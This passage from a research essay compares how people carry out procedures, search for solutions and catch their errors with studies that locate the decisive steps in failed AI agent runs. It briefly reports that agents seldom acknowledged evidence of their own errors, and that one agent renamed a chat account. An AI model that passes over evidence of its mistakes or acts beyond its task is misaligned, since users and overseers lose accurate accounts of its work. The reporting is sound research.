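Telephone operators have much less choice. In the early 1990s, someone in New England who wanted to charge a call to a calling card could dial 0 and read the card number to an operator. The operator had to establish who was paying, at what rate, and when the connection was complete, and there were hardly any alternative ways to do this. The workstation also would not release a call until the operator had entered all the necessary information, which caught many omissions before they could do harm.

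New England Telephone was considering new workstations, and its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that every second saved on the average call would be worth $3 million a year. The new design had a faster display, a better keyboard layout and fewer keystrokes for most calls. A simple calculation, which subtracted the time saved by the faster display and the eliminated keystrokes, predicted that calls would be 4.1 seconds shorter, saving $12.2 million a year.

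Gray, John and Atwood (1993), in *Project Ernestine*, analysed a calling-card call that took 13 seconds on video. An ordinary GOMS model, which adds up the activities one after another, gave 17.85 seconds. This estimate was too long because operators do several things at once, such as typing in the card number while the customer is still reading it out.

They therefore used CPM-GOMS, which divides the work into much smaller operators, such as perceiving a word, deciding to press a key, or moving a finger. A person can do only one thing of each kind at a time, but can listen, think and move a hand simultaneously unless one action needs the result of another. The longest chain of actions that must happen one after another, called the critical path, determines the length of the call. Any other activity has slack, so it could take a little longer without lengthening the call.

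The team modelled one videotaped call on the old workstation for each of 15 call types. They then used the manufacturer's specifications to model the same calls on the new workstation, without having watched anyone use it. After weighting the results by how common each type was, they predicted that calls would take an average of 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation.

Meanwhile, NYNEX ran its own trial. For four months, 24 experienced operators took real customers' calls on the new workstation, while a matched group of 24 used the old one. The results came from more than 72,000 calls. After an initial month of learning, calls on the new workstation took 0.65 seconds longer than calls on the old one, at an estimated cost of almost $2 million a year.

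The models also explain why a workstation with fewer keystrokes was slower. In a calling-card call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning, but the operator was greeting the customer and waiting for an answer then, so this saved no time. It added one keystroke at the end, when the operator had nothing else to wait for, which made the call longer. The new keyboard also moved the key for ending a call from the left side to the right. Operators had been able to move their left hand to it while the right hand was still typing, but now the right hand had to finish first. Most important, the first line of information, which operators needed to choose a greeting, took 0.57 seconds longer to appear on the screen.

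The close match between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds overstates the models' accuracy. For individual call types on the old workstation, they overestimated the time by as much as 63% and underestimated it by as much as 49%, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. Still, they correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15 types, which is good evidence for the method, and particularly for the claim that total time depends on the critical path.

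A telephone call is therefore only partly like a chain. Nearly every step is necessary, and the operator has little choice about how to do it. But adding up the step times gives the wrong duration for the call, and removing steps can leave the duration unchanged or even increase it. The critical path shows which steps determine the duration, but it doesn't show which errors matter, since mistyping a card number is the same mistake whether or not the typing was on the critical path.

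### The probability of failure in a procedure

Safety engineers can estimate how likely a procedure is to fail with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which starts from something very much like the chain. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the method in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst lists the steps of a procedure and gives each one a probability of error, from tables or from judgement. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and calculates the chance that the whole procedure fails.

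Suppose a technician has to reopen four valves after maintenance and has a 1% chance of forgetting each one. If all four must be open and the errors are independent, the chance of failure is:

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

That is the chain calculation. THERP then adds recovery factors, which are chances to catch an error before it does harm. Let a second person check every valve and miss a closed one 10% of the time. A valve now stays closed only if the technician forgets it and the checker misses it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. The chance of failure drops to:

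1 − 0.999⁴ = 0.4%

This assumes that the checker is just as alert when the technician has made a mistake as at any other time. In practice, the two may share the same wrong diagram, or the checker may trust the technician and barely look. THERP deals with this through five levels of dependence. If p is the chance of failing at a step considered by itself, the chance of failing at it after a failure at the step before is:

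- no dependence: p
- low dependence: (1 + 19p) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6p) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + p) / 2
- complete dependence: 1

With p = 0.10 for the checker, moderate dependence raises the chance of missing a forgotten valve from 10% to 23%, and high dependence raises it to 55%. The table shows what this does to the whole procedure:

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one valve stays closed |
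|---|---|
| No check | 3.9% |
| Independent check | 0.4% |
| Check with moderate dependence | 0.9% |
| Check with high dependence | 2.2% |
| Check with complete dependence | 3.9% |

High dependence takes away about half the benefit of having a checker, and complete dependence takes away all of it.

Dependence has the opposite effect between steps that are all necessary. Suppose nobody checks the valves, but a technician who remembers one is more likely to remember the next. THERP has matching formulas for success after success, and with high dependence the chance of remembering the next valve is (1 + 0.99) / 2 = 99.5%. The chance of forgetting at least one of the four is then:

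1 − 0.99 × 0.995³ = 2.5%

This is lower than the 3.9% for independent errors, as with an agent whose mistakes tend to fall in the same runs.

Swain and Guttmann chose the levels of dependence largely by judgement, as convenient points between none and complete, so their numbers are rough even for people, and it would be a mistake to use them for AI agents. But the method shows how far off the chain calculation can be when someone has a real chance to catch errors. An agent that only rereads its own diagnosis of the login bug may be closer to the bottom of the table than to the second row.

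### How many routes one procedure takes

Task analyses and reliability studies usually start from a procedure that somebody has written down or described, while process mining starts from the records that office software keeps. Each record contains an activity, its time and the case it belongs to, such as a loan application. A case's route is its activities in order of time, and cases with identical routes belong to the same variant.

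In 2015, Massimiliano de Leoni and Felix Mannhardt released a widely used public log of 150,370 traffic fines issued by an Italian police force. The procedure has only 11 kinds of activity, but the fines followed 231 different routes. Three of these routes account for more than four fifths of the fines. In about 38% of cases, the police created a fine, sent it, recorded that the driver had received it, added a penalty and passed the debt on for collection. In about 31%, they created the fine and the driver paid it. In another 14%, the record stops after the police sent the fine, perhaps because some of these cases weren't finished.

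Loan applications are much more varied. A log from a Dutch bank, published for a 2012 process-mining competition, has 13,087 applications that followed 4,366 different sequences of events. The most common sequence covers 3,429 applications, which the bank declined after three recorded events. The other 9,658 applications followed 4,365 different sequences, an average of about two applications per sequence.

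The second figure includes many differences that didn't matter, because swapping two activities or making one more phone call is enough to create a new variant. Planning researchers' counts similarly include every order of the same actions. But the logs don't record anything people did away from the software, so the figure may also miss some differences.

A more basic problem is that the cases themselves differ. A driver who pays at once doesn't get a penalty for late payment, and a bank has no reason to make an offer to someone it has turned down. Much of this variety comes from what task analysis calls conditional plans, in which the next step depends on the circumstances. Once those circumstances are fixed, the clerk may have no choice, and every remaining step may be necessary. Two hundred routes through a procedure could therefore be two hundred fixed sequences, each for a different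 kind of case. To find out how much freedom there is within a case, researchers would have to compare cases that began with the same facts and reached the same result, and see whether their routes still differed.

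## How people work when no procedure is known

Expert typists and telephone operators know what to do next, but someone looking for the cause of a strange bug has to discover the steps while working.

*Human Problem Solving* (1972), by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, gives the standard account of how people work when they know no procedure. It describes a problem as a set of possible states, with operators that turn one state into another. In chess, a state is a position and an operator is a legal move. The solver starts in one state, can recognise the goal, and has to search for a sequence of operators that leads there.

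A task is a problem in this sense only for someone who lacks a procedure for it. *Human problem solving* (2022), an essay on the book, gives the example of tic-tac-toe. With the same rules, the game is a puzzle for children and boring for adults who know that it always ends in a draw.

Newell and Simon thought that people often search by means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator that reduces it. If something prevents the solver from using that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* explains that they developed the theory alongside a computer model, the General Problem Solver. A guide to the model, *General Problem Solver*, prints the end of one of its logic proofs, a very short one in which goal 16 was to turn "(P or Q) and R" into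 "(Q or P) and R". The program compared the two, found a difference on the left, applied a rule that swaps the order, and found nothing more to change.

In one of Newell and Simon's everyday examples, a parent has to take a child to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, and a car would do that, but the car needs a new battery, so the parent has to phone a repair shop. These subgoals are necessary only because the parent decided to drive, and taking the bus would require none of them. Many of the steps in a finished piece of work also follow from an earlier choice, and a different choice would have led to different steps.

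### The path searched and the path in the solution

Newell and Simon studied how people search by asking them to think aloud and drawing the results as graphs. Each point represents what the person knew at one moment. Applying an operator adds a point to the right, and going back to an earlier state starts a new row underneath. The graph shows where people backtracked and which lines of search they abandoned.

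One of the puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The last column gives T = 0, because 5 + 5 = 10. In the second column from the left, O + E ends in O, so E must be 0 or 9. Since T is 0, E is 9. A few more deductions lead to 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970 without any guessing.

A solver who misses the clue about E may start guessing. R is the last digit of L + L + 1, so trying L = 1 makes R = 3. But R is also 5 + G, plus any carry, so R must be at least 6, and the guess fails. Trying L = 2 makes R = 5, which is already taken by D. The graph would show both guesses, but neither is part of the solution.

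A wrong guess does little harm if a contradiction soon exposes it. Wrongly ruling out L = 8 is much worse, because that is the right answer, and the solver will now search only among wrong ones. A programmer makes the same mistake by ruling out the file that contains the bug after a careless test. So even in a search with many alternatives, one error can do as much damage as a failed step in a fixed sequence, and it may be hard to notice because ruling something out looks like progress.

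Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, valued the framework but argued that it needed an addition to explain why people's behaviour varies and why they improve with practice.

### Plans that change on the way

Everyday planning has fewer strict rules than puzzles do. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, studied people who thought aloud while planning a day of errands in an imaginary town. They had a map and more errands than they could fit in, so some were optional. Most could be done in any order.

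The people in the study moved back and forth between outlining the day and filling in the details, whereas a top-down planner would settle the outline first. Someone might choose the most important errands, notice while working out a route that several other shops were nearby, and rearrange the day around that part of town. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning. In their model, many mental "specialists" each suggest one kind of decision, such as which errand to do next or how to approach the whole plan, and nothing coordinates them systematically. Murdock (1997), summarising a conference paper on the model, attributes the opportunism to moving between levels of detail. The paper illustrates the model with the record of one person, which shows that people can plan this way but not how often they do.

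Raymonde Guindon found much the same in software design. In 1990 she published an analysis of a handful of experienced designers who thought aloud while designing control software for a set of lifts. They didn't work steadily from the general to the particular. According to *Design, Develop, Create* (2010), a blog on managing such work, she concluded that opportunistic decomposition suits ill-structured design problems better than top-down decomposition does.

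*More or less following a plan during design* (1990) reports Willemien Visser's observations of a mechanical engineer writing the specifications for the control system of an automated machine tool. The engineer said he was following a hierarchical plan, but he followed it only as long as that took less mental effort than the alternatives, and left it whenever another action looked more worthwhile. Hierarchical task analysis relies heavily on what workers say about their jobs, so an analyst who had only interviewed this engineer would have described a much more orderly task than the one he carried out.

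There is evidence on the other side, some of it from the same researchers. Guindon described top-down decomposition as a special case for well-structured problems, where the designer already knows how to divide up the work correctly. That covers a lot of professional work, since people are often paid to do things they have done before. But Visser (1994) says in *Organization of Design Activities* that even experts on routine tasks work opportunistically, though with some hierarchical episodes.

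The two views may be compatible. Someone who has designed ten lift controllers knows what parts the eleventh will need, but can still work on them in an unplanned order. Familiarity probably fixes the list of parts more firmly than the sequence. The samples are too small to show how common each pattern is. A designer who moves freely between parts, rather than treating each stage as closed, can go back and change an early decision, and this matters more for success than the order of work.

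### How people choose subgoals

One reason people divide tasks into stages, even when they don't follow a fixed plan, is that it reduces the number of sequences they have to search. Suppose every state offers three moves and the goal is ten moves away. A solver who tries every sequence may have to examine up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A solver who knows a state halfway along a solution has to examine at most 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

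Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, built a theory on this idea. Their example is someone who wants to walk from work to the post office and heads first for a familiar café, because the rest of the route is easier to work out from there. The value of aiming for a subgoal z from a state s is:

R(s, z) = average of (−steps in the plan − time spent finding the plan)

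The best set of subgoals gives the highest total value, averaged over all the journeys a person might have to make in that environment. The best subgoals depend on how the person searches. A halfway point helps a methodical searcher but slows down someone wandering at random, who could well have reached the goal without passing through it.

To test the theory, the researchers drew 30 networks at random from the 11,117 ways of connecting eight places. Each of 806 people learned one network by making 30 journeys through it, with some shorter trips in between. The places sat at random positions around a circle, and during a journey the screen showed only the connections from the current place, which made it harder to find a route just by looking. Participants then named a place they would visit on the way from A to B, and said which place, if any, they would set as a subgoal.

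Among theories that explain what subgoals are for, the one based on search effort predicted the answers best, provided it assumed that people search a few moves ahead and then gradually further. A simple rule predicted them even better: choose a place that lies on many of the shortest routes between other places. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this rule as a shortcut, since working out the search effort would itself be a lot of work.

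People who more often said they would head straight for the goal tended to take longer routes, though the correlation was modest (0.29). The subgoals people named were only a weak guide to the routes they had taken. When a participant had taken one of several equally short routes, it passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a randomly chosen shortest route.

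A café that lies on many routes can make a walk easier to plan, but it isn't a landmark in the sense used in automated planning, because other routes avoid it. Similarly, when people list the stages of a job, they may include some that aren't necessary but make the job easier to think about. Such a list makes the job look more sequential than it is.

The experiment was an easy test of planning. The map had only eight places, participants saw all of it between journeys, and every connection ran both ways, so they could reverse any step.

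### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Being able to go back helps only people who realise they have gone wrong. Psychologists distinguish slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, someone does something other than what they intended, such as pressing the wrong key. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong, as when someone chooses the wrong formula.

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, recorded ten people thinking aloud while they solved two statistics problems. The ten people noticed 25 of their 56 errors (45%), most often because a calculation gave an extreme result. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes two later studies of 16 people each. In the first, Allwood (1984) found that people noticed 69% of their errors. In the second, Antonio Rizzo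 and colleagues (1987) gave people tasks on a computer database, and they noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors (86%).

| Study | Kind of error | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistics problems | Carrying out a step wrongly | 87% |
| Allwood, statistics problems | Using a wrong method | 52% |
| Rizzo, tasks of varying complexity | Slips and lapses | 84% |
| Rizzo, tasks of varying complexity | Applying a familiar rule wrongly | 86% |
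| Rizzo, tasks of varying complexity | Reasoning wrongly about something new | 82% |
| Rizzo, repeated searches of one record | Slips and lapses | 95% |
| Rizzo, repeated searches of one record | Applying a familiar rule wrongly | 94% |
| Rizzo, repeated searches of one record | Reasoning wrongly about something new | 68% |

Allwood's figures imply that people noticed only about a quarter of their remaining errors, more than half of which were skipped steps. A high overall detection rate can therefore hide a low rate for some kinds of error. If people notice each error independently at Allwood's rates, someone who carries out two steps wrongly and uses a wrong method will notice all three errors only 39% of the time (0.87² × 0.52).

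People also notice different kinds of errors in different ways. In Rizzo's tasks of varying complexity, they caught 72% of slips and lapses by suddenly realising that they had made an error. They caught only 15% of errors in reasoning about something new this way, and in 57% of cases they became suspicious because a result looked odd. A person can recognise a mistyped name without seeing its consequences, but usually notices a wrong diagnosis only after it produces a result that differs from what they expected.

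*Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf et al., 1994) found that computer users noticed 96.5% of their errors in a field study of ordinary office work, a higher rate than in two laboratory experiments. Errors in complex tasks were harder to notice. The computer helped to reveal at most 22% of errors, and half were ones that only the user could have detected.

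In *Error handling in office work with computers*, Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues observed 198 German office workers, who made 1,155 errors and spent about 10% of their computer time handling them. According to Prumper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), experts made no fewer errors than novices, except for errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but they spent less time handling errors. This is evidence against the view that people succeed at long tasks by getting every step right. Quick repair may also partly explain people's low Weibull κ in METR's data.

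A hospital study from 1962, which Alexander also describes, gives a very different picture. An observer saw nine nurses make 93 errors with medicines, and the nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were doses that the nurses failed to give. A missed dose leaves nothing to look at, and if the patient got worse, the illness was an obvious explanation. The nurses were presumably no less careful than office workers, but their work gave them far less feedback. Alexander's own analysis of reports by pilots points the same way. Pilots had trouble noticing forgotten actions and wrong intentions, and air traffic controllers usually had to step in. (Slips rarely appeared in the reports, probably because pilots corrected them before anything happened worth reporting.)

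All of these rates depend on how the researchers found out about errors. Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* is a diary study of almost 600 errors and how people noticed them. According to Alexander, other people had to point out only about 16% of the errors, but a diary leaves out any error that no one noticed. The field study of computer users may have a milder form of the same problem, if observers missed some of the errors that the users missed.

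### Ten minutes each

The people in these studies could remember what they had already tried. Ought, a research organisation, wanted to know how much people can do without such memory. It was testing factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard intellectual problems by dividing them into small parts, each of which someone could do without knowing the whole problem.

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe a 2018 experiment in which programmers took turns at math puzzles that required code. Each player worked on the shared notes and program for ten minutes, then handed them to someone who had never seen them. The 103 players started 40 problems and solved four.

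The relay players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is unfair to the relay because the players were inexperienced and their time was spread unevenly across the problems. Of the 40 problems, 15 never had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans say only that the relay was "probably" less efficient, and Goldhaber later added that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

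The individual attempts are more informative than the average. On one problem, 41 players worked in turn and made good progress, but none of them found the one line of code that was wrong. The line was easy to fix, but finding it required understanding both the puzzle and a large program, which was too much for the ten minutes each player had. One person with a whole afternoon might have fixed it. Whether an error is recoverable can depend on how the work is divided as well as on the error itself.

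Players did extra work that a single solver wouldn't have needed. One recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. Players invented ways to help their successors, including labels marking which notes to skip, and some gave up their turns to tidy the document. They made the best progress when the previous player had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

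Ought later switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the checking of an expert's work. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, while a second expert picked quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The researchers scored the argument as a chain, passing it only if every step passed.

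The 49 arguments had about four steps each. With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. The researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and three other settings they report gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Some of the low acceptance of true claims is expected when every step must be accepted. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time.

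Some of the wrong verdicts came from missing context. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds convincing. Readers of the full review would have learned that the characters were immature adults, but the evidence was spread over several passages and didn't fit into a short quotation. Unlike a move in the Towers of Hanoi, even a small step here could require the whole text to judge. Dividing a task into steps doesn't guarantee that somebody can do or check each step separately.

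### What carries over to agents

Agents also have to search when nobody has given them a procedure, but they can backtrack differently. A programmer who abandons an approach has to remember how things stood before, while an agent can restore an earlier copy of the files in seconds. The agent can therefore try approaches that a person would hesitate to try. Restoring the files doesn't undo changes made elsewhere, such as when one agent renamed a chat account "Alex Turner".

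Memory is harder to compare. Within a run, an agent may have an exact record of everything it has tried, which is more than most people have. But that record includes its mistakes, and seeing them makes some models more likely to make others. If the record gets too long, the software may replace it with a summary, and the agent then continues much like a relay player working from someone else's notes. The relay suggests that a clear next step is the most useful thing in such a summary, and that bugs will be the hardest thing to pass on.

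The human detection rates can't be used as estimates for agents, which may miss different kinds of errors. The role of feedback should be more similar, because a missing step gives an agent as little visible evidence of the error as it gave the nurses.

Unlike a person, an agent can also start again with no memory of its first attempt. Suppose a bug has ten equally likely causes and the agent tests them one at a time. It needs 5.5 tests on average if it remembers which causes it has ruled out, and 10 if it forgets after every test and picks again at random. But suppose each test has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the true cause. The agent that remembers will then rule out the true cause in 10% of its searches and never return to it. The agent that forgets will eventually find it, after about 11 tests on average. This works only if the agent doesn't repeat the same mistake in every test.

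## Which steps decided the outcome in recorded agent runs

Researchers can restart an agent from any point in a recorded run, with no memory of what came later, and repeat this many times. If half of the attempts that start after step 10 succeed but none of those that start after step 11 do, step 11 caused the run to fail, even if it looks harmless in the log.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used it to find out where coding agents go wrong. They call the chance of success from a given point the prefix value. If h_t is the record of a run after t steps, then:

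V(h_t) = the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from h_t with the steps it has left

At the start of a run, this is the agent's usual success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, it is zero. The loss at step t is:

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

In a failed run, the losses in success rate, minus any gains, add up to the success rate at the start. Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest loss, which they can measure without judging whether the step contained an error. The usual definition is the step whose correction would have saved the run.

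If a task is a strict chain of necessary steps, every failed run loses its entire chance of success at a single step. Suppose there are ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of success is 60% at the start, 77% after five correct steps and 95% after nine, and one wrong step reduces it to zero. If the agent can partly recover from a bad choice, or if it takes several bad choices to ruin a run, the chance of success will fall in stages.

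### Restarting failed runs

Shen and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, eight times on each of 150 real software problems. Each run could take up to 100 steps, and 68% of runs succeeded. To rebuild the state after a given step, the researchers repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared every output with the original. They dropped any run whose outputs didn't match, which left 47 failed runs.

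They first let the agent continue eight times from points five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between and ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the loss was more gradual. The largest loss came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. In one run, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting library. Of 32 continuations started just before the search, nine succeeded, while none of the 32 started just after it did.

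About 81% of the decisive steps were reading or searching, and only 6% were edits. Reading made up 75% of all steps, though, so a reading step was only slightly more likely than average to be decisive. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results in 60 failed runs, with 20 sudden losses, 40 gradual ones and a median position of 0.27.

Most of these failures look more like a break in a chain of broad stages than a break in a chain of single commands, because the largest loss usually came while the agent was still looking for the cause of the problem. Several weak choices during that search could add up to one failed stage.

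Reading a file also changes nothing in the program, so a different agent could still have fixed the bug from the same files. The damage was in the agent's working record, which now contained a wrong idea. Results from fresh starts support this interpretation. In 30 of the failed runs, the researchers identified a point, after seven steps on average, where starting over looked better than continuing. They then started 240 new runs, each limited to the number of steps remaining at that point, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The real advantage of starting over is probably smaller, because they chose points where continuing had looked especially bad.

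Only two of the 47 runs contained a clear recovery, meaning the chance of success rose by more than sampling error could explain. The sample included only failed runs, so it left out any run that recovered and went on to succeed.

The sample also covers only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so the results describe only failures on tasks it could sometimes solve. Tasks that it never solved produced 224 of its roughly 380 failures. Restarting can't show which step lost those runs, because the agent had no measurable chance of success to begin with.

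The exact positions are also uncertain. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the finished curves, it found the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. A median over many runs is more reliable than any single position, but noise can affect it too.

The step limit also affected which steps were decisive. A continuation from step 60 had only 40 steps left, and 31% of all continuations ran out of steps. The researchers retested ten runs with the full 100 steps from every point. In six of them, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its old position. Where the two results differed, it moved later. With the smaller model, it moved later in all ten. Some early errors were therefore decisive partly because the agent didn't have enough steps left to recover from them.

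### What people and models find in the logs

Most research on decisive steps relies on someone reading the log, which takes far fewer resources than restarting the agent hundreds of times. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works by asking four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 runs. Only seven of the 188 answers named the decisive step. That alone proves little because the decisive steps were so uncertain, so the researchers also measured the chance of success just before and after each of 95 steps that the models had marked. The chance of success didn't fall at all at 64 of them.

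Some of those 64 steps may still have done slight damage, since a small drop in the chance of success is easy to miss with 16 continuations on each side. But the two newest models also found a mistake in eight out of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator found a mistake in only one successful run, yet the chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten steps the researchers tested from the annotator's answers.

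Readers of a run tend to notice a wrong idea when the agent acts on it. Edits made up 31% of the steps the models marked but only 6% of the decisive ones. An agent may have had little chance of success for some time before it writes a bad fix.

Wang and colleagues searched the 95 failed runs mentioned earlier for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from their main collection, that fault came at a median of 18% of the way through. It came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. A search for the earliest fault will naturally find earlier steps than a search for the most damaging one. Many of the runs were also very short, with 59 of the 88 coming from a system whose runs typically had nine steps. In a nine-step run, 18% of the way through is only about the second step.

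Anthropic's Claude did all the annotation, and the study reports no check of how often people agreed with it. The runs come from collections published in 2025, and current agents may fail differently. Some failures had a cause outside the agents. In 55% of the annotated runs from one system, a content filter stopped the system, and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had given.

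In the study, agents almost always ignored evidence of their own errors. Of the 68 runs that contained such evidence, agents never mentioned it in 41 and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. Agents often responded to signs of trouble by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the original error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem.

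Wang and colleagues recorded only faults that led to a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also counted other errors. Three people annotated 50 failed runs, some from the same collection, and found 381 errors. Each run had one critical error, which the researchers define as the earliest error whose correction could have led to success. The agents later repaired 205 of the remaining 331 errors (62%). Another 104 lasted until the end, and 22 were never repaired but had no effect, such as miscounting search results when nothing depended on the number.

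The agents repaired four errors per run, so these tasks were not strict chains. In a strict chain, the first error would have ended each attempt. Even so, one unrepaired error was enough to make a run fail.

Qi and colleagues also built a larger collection of 486 failed runs, 400 from simulated customer service and 86 from long software tasks. The critical errors in these runs often came in the middle or towards the end. Three people labelled each run, agreeing closely on the customer service runs and reasonably well on the software ones.

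Two differences probably explain why these errors came later than the losses Shen and colleagues measured. Customer service agents usually ask questions before they do anything irreversible, such as submitting the wrong order, so they can ruin the task only later. The annotators also needed visible evidence of a mistake, so a search in the wrong folder wouldn't count, even if this particular agent hardly ever recovers from it. Agreement among annotators shows that they can apply the same definition, but not that the chance of success fell where they say it did.

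### Departures from the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, February 2026) seems to contradict the finding that agents lose runs early. Lee analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, such as updating an online shop or organising invoices. Lee focused on the 515 model-task combinations where some runs succeeded and others failed. Comparing runs within each combination rules out the model's ability and the task's difficulty as explanations for the different outcomes.

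For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by the model's own family. The overlap between a run's tools and this list is:

overlap = tools in both / tools in either

The overlap between a run's tools and the usual tools is 1 if they match exactly and falls if the run missed some or added others. After 10% of the run, successful and failed runs had almost the same overlap. The difference was about 0.01 at the halfway point, which could easily be chance. It reached 0.015 after 75% and 0.039 at the end.

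Lee's measure misses many early mistakes, so the data don't support a conclusion as strong as Lee's, that agents drift off course gradually and that the results rule out a single early mistake. Suppose the usual tools for a task are search, read, edit and submit. Two agents search and read, but the second reads the wrong file. Both have used half of the usual tools, so both have an overlap of 0.5. The first agent then edits and submits, which raises its overlap to 1, while the second goes on searching and stays at 0.5. The difference appears only near the end, although the second agent made its mistake at the second step.

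Comparing runs at the same percentage of their length is also a problem because failed runs are often longer. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* that failed runs by three coding agents tended to be longer and varied more in length. In Lee's own example, a model fetched some data, wrote a file and finished successfully in six calls. In a failed run of the same task, it made the same first five choices, picked a different tool at the sixth call, and then made 32 more calls outside the usual set. The runs split about 16% of the way through the failed one. Comparing them at their halfway points would match the third call of the successful run with roughly the nineteenth of the failed run.

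Shen and colleagues measured when an agent's chance of success fell, while Lee measured when its choice of tools became unusual. The first can happen long before the second. The studies still agree to some extent, since the chance of success fell gradually in 30 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues restarted. They also used different tasks and models, which could explain part of the difference between their results.

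Lee's data contain some more direct evidence of drift. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was also unusual was 22.7 percentage points higher than after a usual one. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which mistakes in the record lead to more mistakes. But useful detours could produce the same pattern, such as when an agent needs three consecutive calls to an unusual tool to convert a file.

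Successful runs were closer to the usual tools than the average failed run in about 60% of the combinations but not in the other 40%, so an unusual path isn't necessarily a bad one. Lee acknowledges that something else, such as a misread instruction, might cause both the unusual tools and the failure. Lee also found that departures from the usual tools mattered less on longer tasks, and suggested that these offer more chances to recover. That would be the opposite of what one would expect if the steps formed a chain, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

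### Comparing runs from the same situation

Comparing what agents did in the same situation is one way to avoid the problem of run length. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation websites and 1,800 tasks, each with exactly one right answer. Software behind each site recorded the agent's position, what information it had seen, and when its clicks had an effect, such as running a search or opening a product page. The researchers could then compare a successful and a failed run of the same task and find the last state the two runs shared.

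They sorted the splits into three kinds:

- **Wrong branch:** both agents carried on with the task but chose different actions.
- **Premature finish:** the failing agent took the final action, such as placing an order, while the successful one kept looking.
- **Delayed finish:** the successful agent took the final action, while the failing one kept looking.

When an agent took a wrong branch, its first action that differed from the successful run was most often opening a product or message page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). When agents finished prematurely, they had mostly skipped opening detail pages or moving to another part of the site. The two strongest agents, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, rarely finished without a search that the successful run had made, but three smaller agents did so in 10% to 16% of their premature finishes.

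These kinds of split fit the three positions in different ways. A premature finish resembles a failure in a chain, because the agent skips a check and then ends the run. A wrong branch may be easy to recover from, since an agent that opens the wrong page can usually go back. In a delayed finish, the agent continues past the point where another agent finished successfully, and then fails. The task didn't require the extra steps, but they gave the agent more chances to go wrong.

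The last shared state isn't always where the failing agent lost the task, though. Two successful runs can also split, for example when one agent opens product A first and the other opens product B. To tell a harmless difference from a decisive one, researchers would have to restart the agent on both sides of the split, as Shen and colleagues did. Chung and colleagues' websites would suit this test because the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

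### Stages that people and agents share

The studies so far mostly examine where runs went wrong. The strongest evidence that runs share a common sequence comes from a comparison of people and agents. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 tasks to 48 experienced freelancers, three per task, and to four agent systems. The tasks included analysing data, writing documents and designing a company's landing page. People could use any software they liked, and a recorder captured their keystrokes, clicks and screens.

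To compare such different recordings, the researchers split them wherever the screen changed a lot. A language model then merged related pieces into steps and named the purpose of each, such as cleaning the data or making the slides. The model also matched steps between runs, and people corrected the matches.

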